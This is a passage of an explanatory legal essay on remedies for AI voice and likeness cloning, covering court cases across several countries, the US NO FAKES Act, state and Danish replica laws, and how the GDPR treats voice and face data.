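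The Beijing Internet Court's ruling of April 2024 is closer to the narrator's case. A dubbing artist had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which passed the recordings to a software company that turned them into a text-to-speech voice. She found out when she heard her voice in audiobooks she had never recorded. China's Civil Code extends the rules on a person's portrait to their voice, and the court held that this covers an AI voice if the public can link it to the person. It also held that owning the copyright in her recordings did not give the media company the right to license her voice for AI. The two companies had to pay her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, and she got an apology. A narrator who has signed away the recordings can therefore still have a claim in China.

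Japan followed on September 30, 2026, in a case brought by Kenjiro Tsuda, an anime actor known for his deep baritone. He had demanded that TikTok take down more than 180 videos that narrated urban legends in what sounded like his voice. The Tokyo District Court held for the first time in Japan that people have a right to their own voice, and that deliberately exploiting the commercial appeal of Tsuda's voice infringed that right, according to Lazer 99.3's Associated Press story, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026). The court still dismissed his claim because the account had closed and TikTok no longer had copies of the videos to delete, as Amber V explains in *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* (2026).

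Indian judges move much faster, at least for stars. In 2023 the Delhi High Court ordered a group of websites and sellers to stop exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's voice and image. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh a similar order against AI tools that cloned his voice, and the singer Asha Bhosle won one in 2025. These are interim orders, which a judge can grant within days or weeks, often before hearing the other side. They require the named defendants to stop but don't award compensation.

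British law has no general right to one's image or voice. A celebrity there usually sues for passing off, which means proving an established reputation, a misrepresentation that the celebrity endorsed something, and resulting damage. Rihanna won such a claim against Topshop over a T-shirt with her photograph on it, and the Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in 2015. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won £2,000 from a radio station that had doctored a photograph to show him listening to its broadcasts, and the Court of Appeal raised the award to £25,000. In 1959, however, the courts refused to halt Heinz commercials in which another actor imitated the voice of the actor Alastair Sim. An unknown British voice actor would have little reputation to rely on and would probably do better to sue for breach of contract.

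### Who has collected

Before any of these AI rulings, the Canadian voice actor Bev Standing had shown that an individual can get a settlement from a large company. She recorded what she thought was material for translations, then heard her voice reading out TikTok users' captions. She sued TikTok in May 2021, and they settled within months for an undisclosed sum.

| Person copied | Defendant | Timing | Result |
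|---|---|---|---|
| Bette Midler | Advertising agency | Ad in the mid-1980s, verdict in 1989 | $400,000 |
| Tom Waits | Snack maker and its agency | Ad in 1988, appeal ruling in 1992 | $2.375 million, plus legal fees |
| Bev Standing | TikTok | Sued in May 2021, settled that year | Undisclosed sum |
| Chinese dubbing artist | Media and software companies | Judgment in April 2024 | 250,000 yuan and an apology |
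| Manfred Lehmann | YouTuber with a shop | Sued in 2024, judgment in August 2025 | €4,000 |
| Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage | Start-up, now bankrupt | Sued in May 2024, on hold since May 2026 | Nothing so far |
| Kenjiro Tsuda | TikTok, over an anonymous account | Judgment in September 2026 | A right to his voice, but no order |

Everyone in the table makes a living from their voice, and everyone who received money had sued an identifiable defendant with an income. The large American awards came from cases about advertising campaigns with corporate budgets. Plaintiffs in the AI cases have received far less, though there are too few cases to conclude that awards will stay low.

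Because litigation is expensive, it also favors people backed by an estate or a record label. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that the owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights are each suing Suno and want hundreds of millions of dollars. Even in the Isbell suit, Suno argued that the first plaintiffs couldn't sue under the laws of states where they didn't live. Their lawyers responded by recruiting artists from ten more states, and the suit now relies on the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico. A receptionist whose voice is used in a local gym's ad can't recruit plaintiffs in other states like this.

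Her main problem would be how little money is at stake. The Berlin court asked what Lehmann would have charged, and by that measure the receptionist would get close to nothing. California's $750 minimum exists for people like her, but it would pay for perhaps two hours of a lawyer's time. She could recover her legal fees if she won, but might owe the gym's if she lost. She could also seek compensation for distress, as Waits did, but she would have much less evidence to show a jury. A lawyer could help her most by writing to the gym, since a gym that didn't think about the law will probably pull the ad when it hears from a lawyer.

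Publicity rights are of little practical use to a person cloned by an unknown caller. The man who phoned Deborah Del Mastro apparently used her daughter's voice without consent and made money from it, so on paper the daughter meets most of California's requirements, but she can't sue someone who hasn't been identified. Even if the police found him, the *Midler* rule protects only widely known voices, and in New York a private phone call would hardly count as advertising or trade. A broad personality right like Germany's would cover her better in principle, but she couldn't enforce it against an unidentified caller either.

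### The narrator and the soundalike

The narrator has a good claim in New York, California, Germany and China because the company is easy to identify and is selling a recognizable clone. Lehrman and Sage also had written promises, which made a contract claim possible, but the defendant, Lovo, could not survive the lawsuit. Seven years after Sage's recording and more than three after the podcast that exposed the clones, neither has received any compensation. Oetken suggested that Lovo's customers could also be liable under sections 50 and 51, but suing podcasters one at a time for small sums would cost more than it brought in.

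Suing a richer company solves that problem, but plaintiffs may have more trouble showing that anyone can recognize their voices. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that book narrators and others are suing Google and Meta for allegedly using their voices to develop AI systems, and that both companies have asked judges to dismiss the cases. Lehrman's friends recognized Kyle Snow at once. If a company has blended a narrator's recordings with thousands of others, there may be no recognizable voice, which the right of publicity requires.

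A soundalike claim depends on whether the company meant to imitate the voice. David Greene sued Google in California state court in January 2026 under section 3344 and the judge-made rule from Midler's case. Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was about copying recordings and so belonged under copyright law, which overrides state claims of that kind. In July, federal judge Charles Breyer sent it back. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) treats Greene's complaint as one about NotebookLM's output, a voice like his. Copyright doesn't cover voices, which defeated the clone claim against Lovo but helped Greene keep his case in state court.

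Google also argued that *Midler* concerned a human mimic. Breyer answered that the 1988 ruling was about imitating voices in general. By that reasoning, a company probably gains no legal protection in California by generating thousands of synthetic voices and picking the one closest to a star's, even if it never uses a recording of the star. Hedwig didn't need a recording of Midler for the commercial either, and the wrong was setting out to sound like Midler.

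Greene alleges that Google copied him deliberately, whatever the technical method. If Google trained the voice on his broadcasts to get his sound, he should win under either claim, provided he can show that his voice is distinctive and widely known. If Google hired an actor to imitate him, the judge-made rule should still cover him, but section 3344 probably wouldn't, for the same reason it didn't cover Midler. If the actor's natural voice just sounds like Greene's, Greene should lose.

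To support the first possibility, Greene's suit cites a forensic analysis that reported 53–60% confidence that Google had trained the voice on his recordings, according to Particle's *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. If that figure is a probability, it is only slightly better than even odds. Midler and Waits won because the agencies had left evidence of what they wanted, such as the instructions to Hedwig. In Greene's case, the equivalent would be a casting brief or an email about which voice to choose and why. The October ruling that Coats reports lets the suit continue, which normally means Greene's lawyers can ask Google for such documents.

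A well-known broadcaster therefore has a remedy against a soundalike only if the imitation is deliberate, which seems about right. Less famous people have almost no remedy in the United States. The *Midler* rule doesn't protect a retired teacher, for example, even if all her former pupils recognize her in a new AI voice and one of them, now an engineer, chose the voice because it sounded like her.

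## New laws on digital replicas

David Greene can sue Google only because a large audience knows his voice, and New York's statute protects Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage only against uses in advertising or trade. A digital replica right has neither limit. It lets everyone forbid realistic computer-made copies of their voice or appearance, even if the copies aren't used commercially, so the retired teacher whose pupils recognize her in an AI voice wouldn't need to be famous. Both the maker of a copy and the people who distribute it can be liable. Under some of these laws, so can companies whose software exists to copy a particular person.

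The new right is narrower than the old ones in that it generally covers only computer-made copies, so it would have done little for Bette Midler, whose imitator was a human singer.

### Who would be liable under the NO FAKES Act

The most ambitious American version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4591, is still a bill. It would give every individual a federal property right over replicas of their voice and visual likeness. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the May text with a slightly different one. The rules described below on damages, false notices, subpoenas and state law come from the May text.

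The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers performances or appearances the person never gave, and real ones whose fundamental character has been materially altered, such as a softball photo that software has turned into a nude. Remixing a recording with the copyright owner's permission doesn't count.

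This definition doesn't require a replica to be made from a sample of the person. If the male voice in NotebookLM is readily identifiable as Greene's, it could be a replica of Greene even if Google built it entirely from a paid actor's recordings. Google would argue that it is a replica of the actor, who consented. The bill has no rule for a voice that listeners can identify as belonging to either of two people.

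Greene would also have to prove that Google knew, or willfully avoided knowing, that it was publishing an unauthorized replica. If Google sincerely believed it had licensed the only voice involved, Greene would probably lose. So the soundalike case would depend on what the company knew and intended, as it does under the *Midler* rule. The same requirement would protect a podcaster who rented "Kyle Snow" without knowing that the voice was Lehrman's, although Judge Oetken thought Lovo's customers might be liable under New York law.

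Toolmakers are liable in fewer situations. The bill covers a product if its main purpose is to make unauthorized replicas of "specifically identified" people, if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller promotes it for that purpose. Many of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai fit this description, since each exists to generate likenesses of one named person. The description doesn't fit a general voice cloner that copies whatever clip the user supplies, or an app that undresses the person in any photo. A safe harbor protects the makers of such general tools from liability for replicas that their customers publish.

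Lovo's product would be a borderline case. The company sold particular people's voices under invented names, so it could argue that its software didn't produce replicas of anyone "specifically identified". Oetken rejected a similar argument about New York's statute, and another judge might well do the same here.

### Licenses, heirs and money

A living person could not sell the whole right but could license it for up to ten years, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A minor's license could last at most five years, would need a court's approval, and would end when the minor turned 18. Union agreements that address replicas would be exempt from these limits. The committee also added a clause that would stop creditors from taking the right in a bankruptcy.

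Under these rules, Lovo could not have obtained a license to clone anyone through chat messages in which its representative promised that the scripts were only for research. The rules help less against a company that openly states its plans. A narrator who needs work can still agree to let a clone compete with them for ten years, and audiobooks the clone reads under the license may stay on sale after the license expires.

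The right would last ten years after death. Heirs could then renew it five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, if they had made public use of the person's voice or likeness in the previous two years. In the committee's version, keeping a recording on sale would count as public use if the person is identifiable in it. A singer's heirs could therefore renew twelve times by leaving the albums on streaming services and filing the paperwork. The retired teacher's family would normally lose the right after ten years.

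The May text sets minimum awards of $5,000 per work against an individual and $25,000 per work against a company that isn't an online platform. A losing defendant must also pay the plaintiff's legal fees, while a winning defendant recovers fees only if the plaintiff sued in bad faith. That is close to what the U.S. Copyright Office recommended. With a $25,000 minimum plus fees, a lawyer might take the case of the receptionist whose voice turns up in a local gym's ad. California's $750 minimum rarely justifies taking such a case.

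A person whose clone appears in a gym's ad still might not collect damages, because a defendant that isn't an online service escapes liability if it takes the material down as soon as feasible after learning of the violation. A gym that bought the ad from an agency could pull it and owe nothing, but one that ordered the clone itself knew from the beginning and should have to pay.

### Notices and the heckler's veto

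Platforms that host users' uploads become liable only after a formal notice or court order, or if they deliberately avoid receiving one. To stay protected, a platform must remove the reported replica as soon as technically and practically feasible. It must also remove later uploads with the same digital fingerprint. The fingerprint can be a cryptographic hash, which changes if somebody crops the video, so the platform may catch only exact copies. The person copied can also ask a court clerk for a subpoena that makes the platform identify the uploader, which would help if the account is anonymous.

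The bill exempts a number of uses:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage to which the replica is relevant
- documentaries and historical or biographical works, unless they give a false impression of being authentic
- bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- fleeting or negligible uses
- advertisements for any of these, if the replica is relevant to the work

None of the exemptions applies to sexually explicit depictions. A label saying that AI made the replica is no defense by itself.

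Supporters point to this list when critics raise free speech concerns. MusicRow's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026) reports that they say the bill would protect all Americans, not just celebrities, expressly protect news reporting and parody, and reduce litigation by creating one national rule. In *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, Senator Blackburn's office cites the Baltimore school principal as its example of an ordinary victim. He is a good example because the colleague accused in his case wasn't selling anything.

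Critics are more worried that lawful posts will be removed before a judge considers the bill's exceptions. In *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) argues that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. CyberScoop reports that a coalition of civil society groups calls the notice system a "heckler's veto" because public figures and advocacy groups could flood platforms with complaints about content they dislike. The coalition says, for example, that the bill would make it illegal to post the AI-generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. It might, since the picture was funny without obviously commenting on anything, though a court could treat it as parody.

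The incentives support the critics. Under the May text, a platform that makes a good-faith effort to comply still owes at least $25,000 if it keeps up a replica that turns out to be unlawful. Suppose its staff are 90% sure that a video is satire. Keeping the video up has an expected cost of

0.1 × $25,000 = $2,500

which is far more than an ordinary video earns. Removing lawful satire carries no penalty. For a platform that makes no effort to comply, the price is $5,000 per display, up to $750,000 per work, a ceiling it would reach after 150 displays.

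The sponsors did give uploaders some protection. An uploader can send a counter-notice, which in the May text needs a signature witnessed by a notary. The platform may restore the video after at least 14 days unless the complainant sues. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a video in a notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exemptions in good faith counts as knowing misrepresentation. The penalty is tougher than in the copyright takedown law the bill is modeled on, which sets no fixed penalty for a false notice. But it wouldn't deter a politician who sincerely believes an insulting video isn't satire.

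### One senator's objection

Sixteen senators, eight from each party, introduced the bill on May 20, 2026. It revised an April 2025 version and has a House companion, H.R. 8915, according to Ripon Advance's *Updated NO FAKES Act proposed by Salazar, Blackburn*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on June 18, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The vote was unanimous, but three Republicans on the committee raised free speech concerns, including Ted Cruz, who doubted that the text protected parody well enough, according to Complete Music Update (2026).

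Cruz acted on that doubt on September 30, when he blocked the bill from passing the Senate by unanimous consent, which skips a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's lead sponsors, had made the request. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting, says he asked whether the bill could cover satire from The Onion or the AI videos that President Trump shares. Chris Coons, the other lead sponsor, replied that the bill had been through hearings, technical review and committee votes and was the most "ready-to-go" AI bill there was.

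There is no report of a Senate vote since then. According to ArcaMax, Blackburn's staff have also been negotiating with the White House over a larger package that would combine the bill with child safety rules and limits on state AI laws. That might help the bill pass, or it might tie it to a dispute over something else. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

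### State laws already in force

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) took effect in July 2024. It protects any sound readily identifiable with a particular person, whether it contains their actual voice or a simulation. It prohibits knowingly making someone's voice or likeness available to the public without permission, and it covers software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorization. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract. Because it covers simulations, the act is a more promising basis for challenging a soundalike than California's section 3344, which covers only the person's own voice.

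Since January 2025, Illinois's publicity law has prohibited knowingly distributing a recording that contains an unauthorized digital replica. People who help after learning of the violation can also be liable.

California and New York did more for performers. Both now void a contract term that lets an employer use a replica in place of work the performer would otherwise have done in person. This applies when the term doesn't describe the intended uses with reasonable detail and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. A narrator could use this to challenge a vague clause. It wouldn't have helped Lehrman and Sage much, since they say they never agreed to cloning.

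New York's and California's laws specifically on digital replicas protect people who have died. New York's, from 2021, covers deceased performers. California's, from 2025, lets heirs recover at least $10,000 if someone uses a replica of a deceased personality in a film or recording without consent.

Rulings under these newer provisions are hard to find. Lehrman, Sage and Greene all relied on older publicity law. The Isbell suit against Suno, which invokes the publicity laws of 14 states, may lead to a ruling on one of the newer provisions.

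The NO FAKES Act would leave these laws in place. The May text would block state claims over replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on January 2, 2025, one day after the Illinois and California laws took effect. States could also keep passing laws on sexual and election-related replicas. A company operating nationwide would therefore have to follow the federal rule and several state laws.

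### Denmark's bill

Denmark's proposal, which has had more attention abroad than any American state law, is still a bill, although many websites describe it as already in force. The government reached a broad political agreement on it in June 2025 and published a draft that July. The draft in the Danish parliament's files has a start date of March 31, 2026, but by January 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) expected it to take effect in July. The European Commission issued an opinion on the draft in February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented a bill to parliament on October 8, 2026 and hopes it will take effect around the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). No report of a final vote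 has surfaced.

The Danish bill would amend the Copyright Act. In the 2025 draft, a new section 73 a would prohibit publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's characteristics, such as face and voice, without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after death. It would cover people of any nationality, so an American narrator could rely on it against a clone published in Denmark. A separate section would protect performers against imitations of their performances.

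*Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, by the Swedish law firm Lindahl, explains that under Denmark's 2025 draft law a court could order an imitation removed or destroyed, and that victims could seek damages. They would have to sue for damages themselves, because the Copyright Act's criminal penalties wouldn't apply.

Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright professor, criticized the Danish bill and a similar Dutch one for using copyright, calling them the right idea in the wrong legal framework. A written question to the culture minister, which Folketinget published in October 2025, summarizes his objection that copyright traditionally exists to help people share and exploit creative work through licenses and payment, while the Danish bill is meant to stop people from sharing imitations. *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes* (Visser, 2026) compares the Danish bill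 with the Dutch one, a private member's bill by Rosemarijn Dral.

Hugenholtz's objection matters most to people who are short of money. If the right to a face is property, like a copyright, companies can offer to buy the use of it, and mostly people who need the money will accept. A personality right treats the face as part of the person, so the law can more easily let people withdraw their consent when their circumstances change.

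The European Parliamentary Research Service gives the usual practical reason for putting the Danish protections in copyright law, which is that people would have a legal basis for using the Digital Services Act, the EU's rules for platforms, to get imitations removed. The Act covers any content that is illegal under EU or national law, so Denmark could have put the same prohibition in its privacy law to the same effect. Copyright law does add Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which makes large sharing platforms liable for their users' uploads unless they try to license or block them. A written question asked why the government had linked its new rights to that article, and the ministry had not yet answered.

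People already sell the use of their faces and voices under personality rights, as Manfred Lehmann does when he dubs films, so the terms of the license matter more than which statute contains the right. The American bill calls the right property, but it limits licenses to ten years and forbids people from selling the right itself during their lifetime. These limits give people more protection than the Danish copyright label might suggest is possible.

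| Law | Status | Whom it protects | Set minimum award |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act | Bill, blocked in the Senate on September 30, 2026 | Everyone, and heirs for 10 to 70 years | $5,000 or more |
| Tennessee | In force since July 2024 | Everyone | None |
| Illinois | In force since January 2025 | Everyone | $1,000 |
| California's replica statute | In force since January 2025 | Dead personalities | $10,000 |
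| New York's replica statute | In force since 2021 | Dead performers | $2,000 |
| Denmark | Bill, presented in October 2026 | Everyone, until 50 years after death | None |

### The governor and the data centers

Governor Josh Shapiro probably would lose a replica suit over Stacy Garrity's ad, and I think he should. In the ad, a synthetic Shapiro thanks "big, beautiful data centers" for making it. This is an obvious joke that makes a political criticism, so the American bill's exemption for satire and commentary fits it well. The Danish bill also allows satire, parody and political criticism, except for misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). A dispute over campaign money hardly poses that kind of danger.

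Ken Paxton's ad is a harder case because viewers can't tell James Talarico's real words from the altered ones. Paxton could call it criticism, but the American exemption covers only "bona fide" criticism, and a judge might think that secretly altering an opponent's words fails that test. A law aimed only at deceptive election deepfakes would be simpler to apply, but such laws have had trouble in court. California passed one in 2024, and Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down the next year.

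Stampe concedes that the line will be difficult to draw, and she wants the courts to draw it. She has a personal reason to care, because someone turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She told B.T. that a satire label at the end didn't make it feel less invasive. Many people would agree with her, but a politician's discomfort can't be the test, because politicians could then block jokes about themselves.

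Takedowns are the greater danger to satire. Suppose the NO FAKES Act had been in force this autumn, and Shapiro's campaign had sent YouTube a notice about Garrity's ad on October 20. If her staff had returned a notarized counter-notice on October 22, YouTube could have restored the ad on November 5 at the earliest, two days after the election, even though Garrity was legally in the right throughout. The bill's sponsors could reduce this risk by letting platforms leave political satire up without penalty until a court rules, though some vicious fakes would stay up too. That seems a fair tradeoff for candidates, who can answer in public.

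### A private call

Publicity about these laws tends to obscure whether a phone call counts as making a replica available to the public. Deborah Del Mastro's caller, for example, played a voice to one person.

If the voice was a clone, it almost certainly meets the American definition of a replica, which covers transmissions as well as recordings, because the mother identified the voice as her daughter's. But the bill creates liability for specific acts, and the relevant clause begins with "the public display, distribution, transmission, or communication" of a replica. A lawyer for the daughter could argue that "public" describes only the display, so that any transmission counts. That reading is unlikely to be right, because the clause goes on to "otherwise making available to the public", and "otherwise" implies that the earlier acts are public too. American copyright law, whose vocabulary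 the bill borrows, also treats a transmission as public only if it can reach people beyond a family and its social circle, which a call to somebody's mother does not.

The other laws lead to the same answer. Tennessee and Illinois both require that the voice reach the public. The Danish draft uses the phrase "for almenheden" ("to the public").

Even a broader law would give the claim to the daughter, whose voice the caller used. Her mother, who lost the $5,400, would have no claim under the replica laws. The daughter would have to collect her award, at least $5,000 under the May text, from a man nobody has identified. The subpoena wouldn't identify him, because it applies to online platforms that have received a notice, and there is no post to report.

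Whether a cloned call counts as public may depend on how many people hear the same replica. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. That call was plausibly public, even though each voter heard it alone. A gang that clones the voices of a thousand daughters and calls their mothers probably isn't communicating with the public, because only one person hears each replica.

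These laws prohibit publishing a replica, so a boy who makes nude images of his classmates and shows them to nobody isn't liable. Posting them on Instagram would clearly count as publishing. Sharing them in a group chat of six friends probably wouldn't, but sharing them in a chat with half the school probably would. If the NO FAKES Act had been in force when the Lancaster images were made, and the boys had published all 350, the minimum award would have been 350 × $5,000, or $1.75 million. That averages almost $30,000 for each of the 59 girls, who would have had to collect it from two teenagers. Laws written specifically for sexual images rely less on monetary awards.

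## Voices and faces as personal data under the GDPR and biometric laws

Replica laws mostly protect people after somebody has published a clone. Data protection law applies earlier, when a company first records a voice or downloads a photograph, so it covers the sample as well as the clone. The main one is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018 and which Britain kept in its own version after Brexit. It puts duties on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use information about people. Every EU country has a regulator that handles complaints for free and can ban a practice or fine the controller. Lee and Sun (2025), in *Vocal Identity Under Siege by AI Voice Cloning Technologies*, treat data protection as a third way to protect a voice, alongside publicity and personality rights. Illinois has a narrower law on biometric data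 that lets people sue for fixed sums.

### From a recording to biometric data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A face, a voice, a tattoo or even the surroundings can make someone identifiable without a name, according to *El uso de imágenes de terceros en sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a guide from the Spanish regulator, the AEPD. The same test applies to real and AI-made pictures, so a clone is personal data about the person copied. Privacy Company's *Deepfakes and the GDPR* adds that this applies even if the content is false.

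Someone who clones a voice uses personal data at least three times, when they obtain the sample, generate the speech, and send or publish the result. Each use needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, such as the person's consent.

Biometric data is a narrower category of personal data. Article 4(14), quoted in the *Biometrics insight report* from the ICO, the British regulator, defines it as data "resulting from specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioral characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. Recital 51, one of the regulation's explanatory notes, says that photographs do not automatically qualify (ISW Legal, *GDPR Recitals*). A bank's recording of a customer asking about a mortgage is ordinary personal data, but if the bank turns it into a voiceprint to check who is calling next time, the voiceprint is biometric data.

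Article 9 of the GDPR has the strictest rules, but it covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify a person uniquely. It bans processing such data unless an exception applies, usually explicit consent. A bank's voiceprint clearly falls under Article 9, but lawyers disagree about whether a clone does.

### Does a cloner identify anyone?

Financier Worldwide's *The sweet voices of robots* argues that commercial voice cloning typically falls outside Article 9 because its purpose isn't to identify the person. Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* also treats the aim of unique identification as decisive. A company that clones a narrator's voice already knows who the narrator is and wants the software to speak like them, not to identify them.

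The opposing argument is that cloning is closely tied to identification. Many systems build the clone from an embedding, a list of numbers that describes how a person sounds, and the embedding often comes from a network trained to recognize people, like the encoder in Google's 2018 system. The embedding used to clone a narrator's voice could therefore also be used to find that narrator among thousands of other voices. A clone also succeeds only if listeners identify it as the real person, so identification is arguably part of its purpose.

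Regulators have not settled when Article 9 of the GDPR applies to voice and face cloning. In December 2025 the Italian regulator, Garante Privacy, warned anyone who uses other people's voices or images in AI tools. Its *Avvertimento nei confronti degli utilizzatori dei servizi di generazione di contenuti multimediali* (2026) requires one of the Article 9 exceptions only if technical processing aims to uniquely identify a person. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* quotes that requirement without the condition, which makes the Italian position look firmer than it is. The law firm Mills & Reeve considers it unclear whether analyzing sample images of a person meets the condition.

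The narrower reading is probably right for most clones. Article 4(14) concerns whether data can identify someone, while Article 9 also requires that the data be used for that purpose, a condition that would be pointless if the ability to identify were enough. The wider reading would also make protection depend on software design. A system like VALL-E continues the sound of a clip and needs no separate speaker embedding, so the law could treat two equally convincing clones of one narrator differently. Article 9 more plausibly covers a scammer who clones a voice to get past a bank's voice login, because the aim is to make a machine confirm who is speaking.

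| What somebody does | Biometric data? | Does Article 9 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a voicemail | No | No |
| Makes an embedding in order to clone the voice | Yes, if it can tell people apart | Probably not |
| Compares a caller with a stored voiceprint | Yes | Yes |
| Publishes a fake nude | Not necessarily | Probably, as data about sex life |

As the last row shows, the dispute matters less to a schoolgirl than to a narrator because Article 9 also protects data about a person's sex life. The EU's highest court has confirmed that this protection covers false claims.

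Some defenses against cloning fall under Article 9 more clearly than cloning does. A service that compares each uploaded voice sample with a list of people who never want to be cloned is trying to identify the speaker. People on the list can explicitly consent to this, but a customer who uploads a stranger's voice can't consent for the stranger. The service therefore needs another exception before it can run the check that would protect the stranger.

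### Rights against a company

Even if Article 9 doesn't apply, a company in the EU that did what Lovo allegedly did would still break the GDPR, because consent has to be informed and a narrator who records scripts for research hasn't agreed to the sale of a synthetic voice. Instead of consent, a company can rely on a contract, as Financier Worldwide suggests for commercial cloning, or on its legitimate interests if the person's own interests don't outweigh them. A narrator who changes their mind can withdraw consent at any time but can't simply cancel a contract.

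The GDPR also gives people rights they can use without a lawyer. A company normally has one month to answer a request. The right to erasure works reasonably well against a product like Lovo's "Kyle Snow", which the company can delete. It works less well against a general model trained on thousands of voices, because developers still struggle to remove more than a few voices from such a model. People can also object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

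The right of access may be more useful than either. A German radio presenter who hears what sounds like his own voice in an AI podcast tool could ask the company whether it holds recordings of him and where it got them. David Greene is suing Google in California partly to find out the same thing. If the company tells the presenter it can't tell which recordings are his, he can complain to a regulator, which has the power to inspect.

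All of this requires the person to know whom to ask. The AEPD says that people whose pictures end up in an AI system usually don't know which system it was, how long it kept the picture or where to send a request. The right to erasure is also unsettled for social media. According to Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia ruling, the GDPR displaces Europe’s rules for online speech*, nobody has ever asked the EU court how that right applies to posts on Instagram or TikTok.

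Organizations also have a duty of data minimization, which means holding no more personal data than their purpose requires. If a bank's customers each call once a year and it keeps recordings for five years, a thief who steals the archive gets about five calls from every customer. If it keeps them for six months, the thief gets one call each from about half the customers. One call is enough to clone a voice, so shorter storage protects only the people whose recordings have all been deleted.

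Someone who suffers harm can sue for compensation under Article 82, but must prove the harm. Awards are often small. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested about €100 for people whose only harm was losing control of data leaked from Facebook.

### Two cases from Spanish schools

The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, so it probably doesn't apply to a boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate and shows nobody, although other laws may. The EU court ruled in 2003 that putting information on a public website is not a household activity. Many school cases fall between these two situations, because the image is shared in private messages.

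The Spanish data protection regulator, the AEPD, decided one such case in its *Resolución de procedimiento de apercibimiento*. On October 18, 2023, a girl learned from a friend that a boy was sending out a picture from her Instagram story over WhatsApp, altered so that she appeared naked. Her mother complained that day. In February 2024 the phone company identified the subscriber, who replied in March that the number belonged to a 13-year-old son. The regulator opened formal proceedings in April 2025. It held that the boy was a controller with no legal basis for spreading the picture, but did not discuss the household exemption. It reprimanded him, considering him too young to fine, and did not order him to delete the picture.

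The same regulator did impose a fine in a case from the town of Almendralejo. According to The Irish Times' *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images in landmark sanction* (2025), fake nudes of about 20 girls, made with an app called ClothOff, had circulated among local children and reached pornographic sites by the time the parents found out. The regulator fined the person responsible €2,000, then reduced this to €1,200 because, The Star's *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors* (2025) reports, the offender admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily. GDPR fines go to the state, so the girls received none of the money.

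Unlike a lawsuit, a complaint to the regulator is free for families, and the regulator can investigate for them, as it did when it traced the boy from his phone number. But a reprimand more than 18 months after the picture circulated is of little help to a girl who wants it off her classmates' phones within days.

### Dubbing a news anchor

The satirical Italian show *Striscia la Notizia* took real footage of Enrico Mentana presenting the evening news on the channel La7 and used an AI voice to make him appear to read a script written by the show. Mentana complained. The show's broadcaster, R.T.I., replied that it had licensed the footage from La7, that the clips were satire and that it had labeled them as AI.

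In July 2026 the Italian regulator banned the broadcaster from using Mentana's data this way again, but did not fine it. According to PPC Land's *Mediaset faces 30-day deadline after Italy bans Mentana deepfakes* (2026), the regulator accepted that satire doesn't need consent. But it objected that Mentana appeared in his own studio, talking about real news, without the exaggeration that would have made the satire obvious. It also found the labels too weak for viewers who were inattentive or tuned in halfway through. The license between the two broadcasters did not count as Mentana's permission.

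A Pennsylvania politician can't use the GDPR against a local campaign ad. If the law did apply, Josh Shapiro would probably lose under the Italian standard, because Stacy Garrity's ad is an obvious joke. James Talarico would have a better case, because Ken Paxton's ad mixed altered words with real ones. The standard is still demanding for comedians. The best impressions are convincing at first, so a rule written for inattentive viewers could require a large label on every sketch.

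### A false advertisement in Romania

On August 1, 2018, an unidentified person posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia, saying that a woman offered sexual services. The advertisement included her phone number and photographs. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A court in Cluj awarded her €7,000, and an appeal court reversed the award because Russmedia had only hosted the advertisement.

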